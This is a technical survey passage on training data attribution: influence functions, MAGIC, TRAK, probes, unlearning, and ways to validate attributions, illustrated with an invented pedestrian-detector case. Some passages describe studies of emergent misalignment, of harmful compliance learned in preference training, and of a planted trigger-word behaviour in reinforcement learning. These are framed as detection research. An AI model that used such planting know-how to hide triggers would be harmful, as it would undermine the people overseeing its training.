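After finding a feature that matters, a team will want to know which data changed it. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their misalignment features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. So the documents that activate a feature may not be the ones that would strengthen it in training. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines concept vectors with estimates of how each training example changes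 the model.

Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution, from Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), links individual examples to several features at once. The researchers studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses harmful requests. They chose 75 features that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and fitted a simple formula that predicts refusal from them:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X holds the strength of each feature on each prompt, and Y holds the log probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't". W gives each feature a weight, positive if the feature predicts refusal, and λ keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The researchers then took a single training step on one example, measured how X and Y changed, and calculated the resulting change in W. They did this separately for 200 examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones.

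One training example was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it shifted the feature for violent scenes towards refusal. It also shifted a feature for requests about religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and one for copyright permissions towards compliance. If these estimates are right, a single example can affect several behaviours that someone reading it would have no reason to test.

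The researchers also removed examples whose main effects seemed misplaced and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on 200 test prompts rose from 79.5% to 84.0% when people reviewed the flagged examples, but only to 80.0% when removal was automatic. The larger gain is nine prompts and comes from a single seed, and the researchers didn't compare it with removing the same number of examples at random. The original model scored 85.0% before any fine-tuning, though it refused far fewer of the harmful requests.

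The formula is also a weak predictor of refusals. It was correct on 64% to 70% of test prompts, and on the main mixture of harmful and harmless prompts it beat the simplest guess by only 1.6 points. The attributions describe changes in this formula, so they miss any effect on refusal that the 75 features don't capture. For now, the method is better suited to suggesting side effects to test than to showing that they exist.

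### Evidence that reading activations adds little

Tools that describe a model's activations can seem more informative than they are. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested them with CHIVE, a system that samples 30 answers to a prompt and picks out an unexpected behaviour. To investigate the cause, CHIVE edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error because of misleading parameter names.

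The researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models, three families of predicting models and many ways of using the tools.

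The tools sometimes helped, as with the parameter names, but at other times they left out the relevant information or misled the predictor. They usually described the behaviour and the suspected cause, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never described the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until someone confirms them by changing the prompt or the activations.

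CHIVE is not a direct test of model diffing, because it didn't compare two models and most of its behaviours were simple. But the researchers had chosen these three tools because each had helped in earlier tests on fine-tuned models. The contrast fits the warning in *Narrow Finetuning* that specially fine-tuned models may be unrealistically easy to interpret. Kempf and colleagues found that a cheaper alternative to model diffing, having a language model compare the two models' answers, worked about as well as using a sparse autoencoder and usually described the differences at a more general level.

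### What a diff that finds nothing is worth

A comparison of internals can miss an important change. Most of these methods examine a single layer, and the dictionary of features is incomplete. Minder and colleagues measured how much the crosscoder's dictionary missed by replacing part of the chat model's activations with the original model's and checking how far its predictions moved. Keeping everything from the chat model that the crosscoder could represent recovered 59% of the difference in predictions between the two models, and keeping only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct recovered slightly more. Much of the change in behaviour was therefore in the part of the activations that no feature described.

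How much reassurance a clean result gives depends on how often the method would have caught a real problem. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that the company puts the chance of a harmful hidden change at 20%. Suppose also that its method catches 60% of such changes, like the crosscoder that succeeded on six models out of ten, and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a harmful change is

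(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 0.09

The risk has fallen from 20% to 9%, which is useful but not enough to justify skipping a test. If the method catches only 10% of changes because the new data are a small part of the mixture, the risk falls only to 18%. Even if the method detected all ten planted changes, that result would be consistent with it missing up to about a quarter of similar ones.

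The company can estimate how often the diff would catch a change in its own detector by planting one. It could mislabel a few hundred images of cyclists, mix them into the training data in the same proportion as a real update, and check whether someone who doesn't know about them can find the effect. It should also run the diff on two detectors that differ only in their seed. None of the studies here tested a pedestrian detector, so until the company has run both tests, it has no good basis for treating a clean diff as evidence in its assurance case. A positive finding can be useful before then. If a feature for wheels has become more active and amplifying it produces false alarms, the company knows which images to collect next.

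## Calculating which data caused a behaviour change

The ten invented runs showed that the 4,000 wheelchair images lowered night recall by half a point, but not which of the images were responsible. If a few hundred badly labelled images caused the whole drop, the company could correct their labels and keep the benefit of the rest. Methods for finding the responsible images, known as training data attribution, range from retraining the detector dozens of times to doing one quick calculation per image. The quantity to estimate is still the behaviour of a model trained with the data minus that of one trained without them.

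### Three choices that define the effect

Li and colleagues point out that this difference has no definite value until someone has chosen three things:

- the behaviour, meaning the number to measure on the model, such as its loss on a test image
- the intervention, meaning what happens to the data, such as removing an example or giving it more weight
- the training process, meaning how the model responds, such as full retraining or one further training step

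They call the three together a specification. Using their clothing classifier, they changed one choice at a time and calculated the effects exactly. Changing any of the three could reorder the training images, as happened when they reweighted images instead of removing them. Ranking images by their effect on the loss also gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's raw score for an answer. When they varied the training process, the ranking after one further step was close to the ranking after five, but almost unrelated to the ranking for a model that settles into a new optimum after a tiny change in an example's weight. Two attribution tools can therefore give different rankings even if neither is wrong.

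The choice of which behaviour to measure also matters for large models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions after corrupting some of the answers and some of the written explanations. They then searched for the corrupted examples with several attribution methods, and scored each search from 0 to 1 by how consistently it ranked those examples at the top. The searches for corrupted answers scored 0.64 to 0.94 when the methods measured the effect on the model's choice of answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured the effect on the loss on the explanation. Measuring the loss on the explanation worked better for finding corrupted explanations.

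Recall depends on how many pedestrians the detector finds with enough confidence, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it the same, and its gradient is zero. Most of the methods below need a gradient, so the company would have to replace night recall with something smoother, such as the average loss on night pedestrians. This loss and recall don't always change together. If the detector's confidence in a pedestrian falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the loss rises but the detector still finds the pedestrian.

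### Retraining without part of the data

The most direct method is to apply the definition by retraining the model without some of the data and comparing the results. Suppose the company sorts the 4,000 images into eight groups of 500, one for each city where it recorded them. For each group, it trains five detectors without that group's images, 40 runs in all, and compares them with the five it has already trained on all 104,000 images. If one city's images caused the whole fall in night recall, leaving them out should raise recall by about 0.5 points, which is large enough to detect with five runs. If all eight groups contributed equally, each would account for only about 0.06 points. To measure an effect that small with the same relative precision, the company would need 64 times as many runs, or 320 per group.

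A datamodel makes better use of the runs. According to *Concept Influence*, researchers train models on many subsets of the data and then fit a second, simpler model that predicts the result for a new subset. For the eight cities, it could be

predicted night recall = b + c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₈w₈

Here w₁ is 1 if the subset includes the first city's images and 0 if it doesn't, and c₁ is the estimated effect of those images. If each city's images are included in half of 40 runs, every run helps to estimate all eight effects. For each city, the company in effect compares 20 runs that include the images with 20 that don't, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 points instead of the 0.16 from comparing five runs with five.

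The formula assumes that the cities' effects add up. It also estimates each city's effect when about half of the other new images are missing, which may differ from its effect in the full set. A datamodel with a separate coefficient for each of the 4,000 images could need thousands of runs.

### Working backwards through a training run

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, needs only one training run for each measurement. Every image has a weight w in the loss, normally 1. Training is a long chain of small calculations, so the rules of calculus give the effect of a slight change in any image's weight on the final measurement. For the detector, the calculation would go as follows:

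1. The company trains a detector and saves copies of it along the way.
2. It calculates how the average loss on night pedestrians would respond to a slight change in each of the network's final weights.
3. It goes back one training step and works out how slightly more weight on each image in that batch would have changed the update, and so the night loss.
4. It works out how the night loss depends on the network's weights before that step, and repeats the process back to the start of training.
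5. For each image, it adds up the contributions from all the steps.

Storing the network at every step would take far too much space. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for robots, describes how the computer instead rebuilds each intermediate model by repeating the training steps since the last saved copy. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applies the same calculation to models with up to two billion weights.

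The result is exact for tiny changes in the weights of the images. To predict the effect of removing a group of images, the company adds up the numbers for the images in that group and reverses the sign, so one calculation covers every possible group. The calculation takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. A single calculation is enough for the average loss on the 2,000 night pedestrians, while a separate one for each pedestrian would take 2,000 times as much computing.

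MAGIC requires training to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an image's weight roughly doubles the effect, but many standard training routines aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training the network for a few hundred steps first, and treating the result as the starting point, can be enough to fix this. This fits with Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive at the very start of training. However, the calculation then leaves out any effect the data had during those first steps.

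MAGIC analyses one particular model, so the company would have to repeat the calculation with several random seeds and average the results to learn how the images affect a typical detector.

### Deriving the influence function

An influence function needs only the finished model. The method comes from statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought it to modern machine learning. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the version for a group of examples.

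Let θ stand for the model's weights and ℓ(z, θ) for its loss on example z. Suppose that training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over all N examples. At that point the gradient of the average loss, ∇R(θ), is zero. Now give every example in a group S a little extra weight, ε. The best weights move to θ(ε), where the new gradient is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε × Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The sum runs over the examples in S. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

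H × dθ/dε + Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ × Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights move. Each example already has a weight of 1/N in the average, so setting ε to −1/N removes the group. Multiplying the resulting shift in θ by the gradient of the measurement f gives the influence estimate:

change in f when S is removed ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ × Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

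The gradients ∇ℓ describe how strongly each example pulls on the weights. An example that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, so its estimated influence is zero. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the pull into a change in the weights. This change is small in directions where the average loss rises steeply, because moving the weights would raise the loss on the other examples. Where the loss is flat, even a weak pull can cause a large change. The gradient ∇f picks out the part of the change that affects the measurement.

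A positive result here means that the measurement rises when the group is removed, but other work uses different conventions. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. A company that confuses these conventions could delete its most useful images.

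### Five numbers, and why groups are harder

The formula is easy to check on a model that is just an average. The data 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 have a mean of 10, which is the value of θ that minimises the average of the losses ½(θ − z)². The gradient of each loss is θ − z, and H is 1. If the measurement is the mean itself, ∇f is also 1, so the predicted shift from removing z is (10 − z)/5.

| Numbers removed | New mean | Actual shift | Predicted shift |
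|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | −5 | −4 |
| 8 | 10.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 8 and 30 | 4 | −6 | −3.6 |

The prediction for 30 is too small because the formula uses the Hessian of all five numbers, although only four remain after the removal. When k of N numbers are removed, the predicted shift in the mean is always (N − k)/N of the true shift. That is 80% for one number here and 60% for two. For 4,000 images out of 104,000 it would be about 96%, so if a detector were as simple as an average, the size of the group would hardly affect the prediction's accuracy.

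The table also shows that even the exact effects of removing single examples don't add up to the effect of removing them together, so a better formula for single examples cannot fix this mismatch. The actual shifts from removing 30 and 8 separately add up to −4.5, but removing both shifts the mean by −6.

In a detector, the gap can be much larger when images resemble one another. Suppose two images show the same wheelchair user at the same crossing. Removing either one has little effect, because the detector can learn the same thing from the other. Adding the two small effects therefore underestimates the effect of removing both, which may be large. When a company adds data, the sum overestimates the effect instead, because each image would help on its own but the second contributes little once the first is there. The 4,000 wheelchair images are alike by design, so they are difficult for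 any method that adds up individual scores.

Summed scores can still be informative. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that summed scores correlated surprisingly well with the real effects of many kinds of group, even where the predicted sizes of those effects were badly wrong. But the paper's theoretical analysis showed that this correlation depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general.

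Researchers have tried to correct the sums in two ways. One is to calculate the movement of θ more accurately. In the example with five numbers, including the next term in ε changes the prediction for removing 8 and 30 from −3.6 to −5.04. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) reports that a second-order correction helped with linear models. For deep networks, neither the corrected nor the uncorrected estimates correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

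Heo and colleagues instead calculate more accurately how the measurement responds to a given movement of the weights. Their method adds a term for every pair of examples in the group, and the term is positive when both examples push the measurement in a similar way. This would not help with the five numbers, where the measurement is θ itself. They tested the method on groups of similar examples in six combinations of a small model and a data set. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the groups improved in all six, by as much as 0.67.

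They also used their method to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning a language model. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3 over seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from choosing at random. Taking the pairs into account raised the average to 66.9. The most influential examples tend to be similar to each other, so a list of them can be highly repetitive.

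*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a group of training examples as a whole, by how much more uncertain a prediction would be without them, instead of adding up their separate effects. The score doesn't use the examples' labels, so it is better suited to finding the images from which the detector learned about a scene than to finding mislabelled images.

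### What deep networks do to the formula

The derivation assumes that training found a single best set of weights. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that a modern network has many equally good solutions, and that developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, which leaves the formula undefined.

The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps only the part of the curvature that can't be negative under ordinary losses, and the small number λ, called damping, ensures that the new matrix has an inverse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the modified formula doesn't estimate the result of retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that it approximates how the existing model would change if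 it were trained to do better or worse on one example, with a penalty for changing its weights or its outputs.

In Li and colleagues' terms, this is a different training process. Even a perfectly accurate influence score for a detector could therefore fail to predict what happens when the company retrains without the images.

The other obstacle is the Hessian's size. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with 10 million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with a trillion.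 EK-FAC then corrects its estimate of the curvature along the main directions.

TRAK treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes to the weights. It then multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it from millions of numbers to a much shorter list while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. The matrix that TRAK has to invert is then small. Users usually average the scores over several trained models. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) describes TRAK as a more practical approximation to datamodels.

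Working backwards through training can be faster than using these shortcuts. For one test image and a small classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. With many test images, TRAK and EK-FAC become faster, because MAGIC needs a new calculation for each image, while the other two take roughly the same time regardless of the number of images.

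### Cheaper scores and unlearning

Leaving out the Hessian gives gradient similarity. The score is the product ∇f · ∇ℓ, which is large if the measurement and the loss on the example depend strongly on the same weights. Multiplying the score by the step size and reversing its sign gives an estimate of how one more training step on the example would change the measurement. In Li and colleagues' exact calculations, its rankings were almost unrelated to those from an influence function, which is a reason not to treat gradient similarity as a rough influence function. A variant called TracIn adds up the scores over several checkpoints, so it partly accounts for how the model reached its final weights.

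Probe-based attribution also avoids gradients. A probe is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a behaviour. The simplest version of the method runs each training example through the model and measures how far its activations point in that direction. *Concept Influence* derives this score from an influence function through a series of simplifications, including removing the Hessian. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. These times exclude preparing the Hessian, which influence functions also need and which takes a lot of computation.

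The simplifications matter most when the data does not resemble the behaviour it causes. Probes worked well at finding the bad medical advice that made a model malicious in general conversation, but they sometimes failed completely when the cause was incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. This is a serious weakness for assurance, because the most worrying effects of a data change are those that seem unrelated to the data.

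But probes can do well on a real problem in the best conditions. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines OLMo 2 7B, an open language model that began to comply with some harmful requests during preference training. In this training, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The model usually refused a plain harmful request, but often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

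The researchers collected 150 such requests that the model had refused before the training and complied with afterwards. They subtracted the activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers and averaged the differences to make the probe. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and measured how closely the result matched the probe. In the pairs that matched most closely, the preferred answer often complied with a harmful request while the rejected one refused.

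Retraining without the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Once the researchers had built the probe, scoring the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for having a language model judge the pairs. The two more expensive methods worked better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. Twenty models had written the answers in the training data, and removing all the data from the worst four cut the rate of harmful answers by 84%. That would also have removed about a fifth of the data if the 20 models contributed about equally.

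Unlearning methods change the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its data. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, use this as a substitute for retraining an image generator without a group of images. They train the full model a little further to minimise

loss = forgetting loss + λ × preservation loss

The forgetting loss steers the model away from what it learned from the group, and the preservation loss keeps its behaviour on the other images close to the original. The group's estimated effect on a generated image is the difference in how well the original and altered models account for that image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this method was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group in turn. Judged against the retrained models, it also identified the main contributing group more reliably than methods that score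 images one by one.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) starts from a model's output and looks for the training examples that influenced it. It adjusts one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then compares the two copies' losses on each training example.

For the detector, the company could unlearn each city's images from one of its new models and see whether night recall recovers. Unlearning may itself damage or improve night recall, so the company would also need to unlearn an equally large random group of images as a comparison.

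### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers usually judge attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. For one test example, they calculate it as follows:

1. They draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same fraction, such as 1%.
2. They retrain the model on each subset and record the real value of the measurement.
3. They use the attribution method to predict the measurement for each subset.
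4. They calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and real values.

The score is the average over all test examples. It is 1 if the method always puts the subsets in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than guessing.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data for a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best earlier method scored 0.25. On a language model with two billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods, including EK-FAC and TRAK, did no better than guessing. The effect sizes predicted by the earlier methods were also off by more than a factor of ten, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale those predictions to show them on the same plot.

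Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to make MAGIC affordable for many test examples. One backward calculation can handle any weighted combination of test examples, so their method, SPELL, chooses a limited number of informative combinations and estimates the individual effects from those. These are their results for 500 test examples:

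| Method | Backward calculations | Image classifier, 1% removed | Image classifier, 5% removed | Language model, 1% removed | Language model, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

SPELL outperforms the other low-compute methods tested, but with a tenth of the calculations it is less than half as accurate as MAGIC. The company can avoid this drop in accuracy if it wants to explain only the average night loss. That average is a weighted combination of the losses on the test examples, so one backward calculation gives its exact gradient.

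The language model's scores are higher, probably because Chen and colleagues attributed only a short period of fine-tuning from a fixed starting point. The image classifier started from random weights. Its scores fell when more data was missing, because the straight-line prediction is less accurate further from the full data set.

Even the high scores may not carry over to the wheelchair images. A random 1% of the data will rarely include both of two near-duplicates, so the test mostly avoids the interactions that make real groups hard to predict. The wheelchair images are 3.8% of the training set and have much in common. The score also does not measure the size of an effect, which the company needs to tell whether removing some images would restore the margin on night recall. Chen and colleagues kept all the randomness in training fixed, so MAGIC's score is weak evidence of how well it would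 predict a run with a new seed.

### From a shortlist to a confirmed cause

An attribution score is best used to decide which groups are worth the cost of retraining. The company could proceed as follows.

The company first specifies the behaviour (night recall), the intervention (removing the images) and the training process (full retraining with new seeds). Because recall is not a smooth function, the company substitutes the average loss on night pedestrians. It calculates this loss on development images to keep the verification set independent.

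The company then scores all 4,000 new images and adds up the scores for groups it defined beforehand, such as cities, cameras and annotation teams. A group's effect is easier to confirm than a single image's, and a group often corresponds to something the company can fix. Suppose the images from one city have by far the most harmful total, and staff find that the annotators labelled the wheelchair users in them but not the dimly lit pedestrians behind. Training on those images would teach the detector to ignore dimly lit pedestrians.

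This is a plausible explanation, but the score and the story are not yet evidence that the images caused the fall. The company trains five detectors without the city's 500 images. For comparison, it trains five more without 500 images drawn at random from the other cities, so that both groups of detectors have training sets of the same size. These are invented results:

| Images left out | Mean night recall in five runs (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
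|---|---|---|
| 500 from the suspect city | 96.0 | 0.25 |
| 500 at random from the other cities | 95.6 | 0.25 |

The difference is 0.4 points, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.77. The company can conclude that the suspect images lowered night recall, but not that they account for four-fifths of the fall, because the interval is too wide. Adding the missing labels instead of removing the images is a different intervention and needs separate runs.

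If the two groups of detectors had shown no difference, the shortlist might have been wrong, or five runs might have been too few. All 4,000 images might also have contributed a little each, or the behaviour change might have been a side effect of the larger training set, for example through a change in the number of updates.

Retraining is essential because the data an attribution method selects can look convincing without having caused the behaviour. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed the data selected by various attribution methods, including probes and EK-FAC, and retrained an OLMo model. For most of the behaviours they studied, no method did better than removing data at random.

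## Checking whether an attribution is right

An attribution method returns a ranking whether or not any of the ranked data caused the behaviour. If the company's scores were pure noise, one city would still come out on top, and staff could probably find something wrong with that city's labels. A company should therefore put an attribution through four checks before relying on it:

- the method can find a cause that someone planted on purpose
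- retraining without the selected data changes the behaviour more than retraining without an equal amount of random data
- the method does better than a simple ranking, such as one based on shared words or on the size of each example's gradient
- the result holds over several seeds

An attribution can be wrong even if the top-ranked examples look plausible. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares ways of tracing a generated image to training images. For a generated skateboarding scene, every method ranked real skateboarding scenes highest, including methods that measured only how alike two images look and used nothing from the model that made the picture. Removing the images those methods chose had relatively little effect.

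### Planting a known cause

The correct attribution is rarely known for real data, so researchers create cases where it is. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this for small language models in *Under the Influence*. They picked a property, such as reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself"), and filtered out every training sentence that had it. They then trained one model on all the text and another on the filtered text, to confirm that the model learned the property only from the removed sentences. Finally, they applied three influence methods to the first model and counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property.

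Filtering cut accuracy from 86% to 54% for words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative sentence. Guessing would give 50%. For facts such as the capital of Poland, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. The models had evidently learned most of those facts some other way, so it would be unfair to fault an attribution method for not tracing them to the removed sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which left 52 facts for one body of text and 261 for another.

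On these questions, up to 86% of the best method's top ten sentences were relevant for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% were relevant for reflexives. For facts, the best results were 35% and 26%. BM25, a standard word-matching formula that needs no model, found the reflexives perfectly. It did about as well as the best influence method on one other grammatical property and worse on the rest.

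These percentages may understate the methods' accuracy. Many of the sentences counted as wrong were related to the property, and a model could plausibly learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". But Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain without those sentences, so nobody knows whether they mattered. The test did favor the methods in one way, because it ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect version ("the boy hurt herself"). For two of the four grammatical properties, the ranking was much less useful without the incorrect version. The researchers used a single seed throughout.

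The company could test the method by planting a fault in its own detector. Suppose it deletes the labels of dimly lit pedestrians from 200 of the 4,000 wheelchair images, retrains, and scores all 4,000 with the method. A random ranking would put about 10 of the altered images in the top 200. If the method puts 150 there, it can find this kind of fault in this detector. Planted faults tend to be crude, so the method may still miss subtler ones.

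### Removing the suspects and retraining

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable evidence for influence functions in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They studied how language models learn a grammatical rule from sentences that don't contain the construction it governs. For each of 15 rules, they ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence and discarded those that contained the construction. They then retrained without the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the text. For comparison, they retrained without 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words.

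They did this with five sets of starting weights, training 270 models in all. For every rule and every set of starting weights, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The test sentences were not the ones used to calculate influence, so the effect carried over to new examples. Removing the sentences for one rule lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that rule and 0.3 points on the others.

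Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by word matching did less damage. For the five rules with enough sentences containing the construction itself, removing 60,000 of those also did less damage. Searching the text for obvious examples would therefore have led to removing less important data, although the obvious examples left behind may have made up for the loss.

Dai and colleagues note that their test confirms only that a group of 60,000 sentences matters, not that any one of them does or that the influence scores predict how large the loss will be. The largest losses generally came on rules that the models had barely learned. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 67 million weights, yet the experiment took about 5,700 hours of processor time. Rosser and Lee got much less encouraging results with a larger model and quite different behaviours, but the two studies differ in too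 many ways to say which difference is responsible.

### Comparing with gradient size

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution works there. The experiment gave a small language model a bonus for some answers containing the nonsense word "QZXBT", but only during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. The model learned to produce that word whenever a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz". (It had seen ten examples of the pairing beforehand, because the bonus alone wasn't enough.)

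The planted cause did affect the behaviour. In a closely matched earlier experiment, leaving out the answers that had earned the bonus lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 points on three seeds, while leaving out the same number of random answers had no effect.

Nautiyal then used several attribution methods to look for those answers. As a control, Nautiyal also ranked training steps by gradient size, without using any information about the behaviour. The table gives the share of top-ranked answers that had earned the bonus.

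| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Attribution did more than four times as well as chance, but gradient size (the middle row) did slightly better on two of the three seeds. This happened because the training method compares the answers within a group, and a group whose answers all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the gradient. The bonus created differences in reward, which made the gradients larger at the steps where it applied. All the methods were detecting which steps had trained the model. Among those steps, none did noticeably better than a random ranking, and none could have done much better, because the experiment stored one combined gradient for all the answers in a step.

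When Nautiyal scored answers individually, another simple ranking, based on the probability the model assigned to each answer, identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradient methods did. This was because the model by then produced "QZXBT" in most of its answers, so an answer without it was unusual.

This evidence comes from one small model with one planted word, and the problem with gradient size partly depends on the training method. But the control takes almost no extra work. A detector team could rank its images by gradient size, and separately by how closely they resemble the night scenes where the detector missed pedestrians. The influence scores add something only if they do better than both rankings.

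### Repeating with new seeds

Nautiyal trained three models with identical settings except for the seed, yet the final models showed the planted behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. The attribution results were also unstable. After correction for how probable each answer was, one method scored 0.62 on the second seed, where 0.5 is chance, and appeared to work. On a fresh sample of answers from the same model, the method scored 0.53, which was indistinguishable from chance.

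Noise from the seed can also make a good method look bad, because it lowers the linear datamodeling score, the correlation between predicted and real retraining results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much the noise lowers that correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of retraining runs per subset, and λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a small image classifier, λ was typically 3.43, even though each subset left out half the images. A perfect method would therefore score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For two language models that started from pretrained weights, λ was 0.19 and 0.39.

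The formula helps show whether a low score comes from noise in the check or from a poor method. With λ at 0.39 and five runs per subset, a perfect method would score about 0.96. The influence method EK-FAC scored 0.46 on that model, so noise explains very little of the shortfall. Vary and colleagues also show how to correct for the noise. A team that trains on each subset at least twice can estimate λ from the differences between runs, and so reproduce the standard five-run score with a fifth to a half of the retraining.

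Checking individual examples takes far more computation. To measure the effect of removing each of 50 text sequences from a set of 1,024, *LoRIF* (2026) trains 51 models for each of 50 seeds: one on the full set and 50 with a different sequence removed from each. That makes 2,550 training runs.

The correct attribution sometimes depends on the random seed. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes retraining an image generator without one group of training images at a time, to see which group's absence most affected a given picture. Models with different seeds agreed on the group only 25% of the time, against 8% by chance. For a single picture, often no group consistently has the largest effect across seeds, so a ranking from one model can't be expected to hold for another. An assessor who wants to fix the data needs each group's average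 effect over seeds.

### Causes that a method overlooks

An attribution can fail even when there is a clear cause. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this best with a benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents stating it. Then they changed one property of the data at a time.

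With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. When the data included irrelevant documents phrased like the test question, TRAK found almost none of the right documents, while word matching still did well.

The researchers traced much of the failure to how the methods score a document. Usually only a few words in it state the fact, but the methods average over all the words, so the irrelevant ones drown out the rest. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of p, then

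gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is −log(p / (1 − p)). A word that the model predicts with 99% confidence gets a factor of 0.01, and one that it predicts with 50% confidence gets 0.5. The better the model has learned a fact, the less the words that taught it count.

Yu and colleagues therefore switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the highest-scoring words in each document. In one difficult case, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents before these changes. Making either change alone raised this to about a third, and making both raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the average gain from both changes was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

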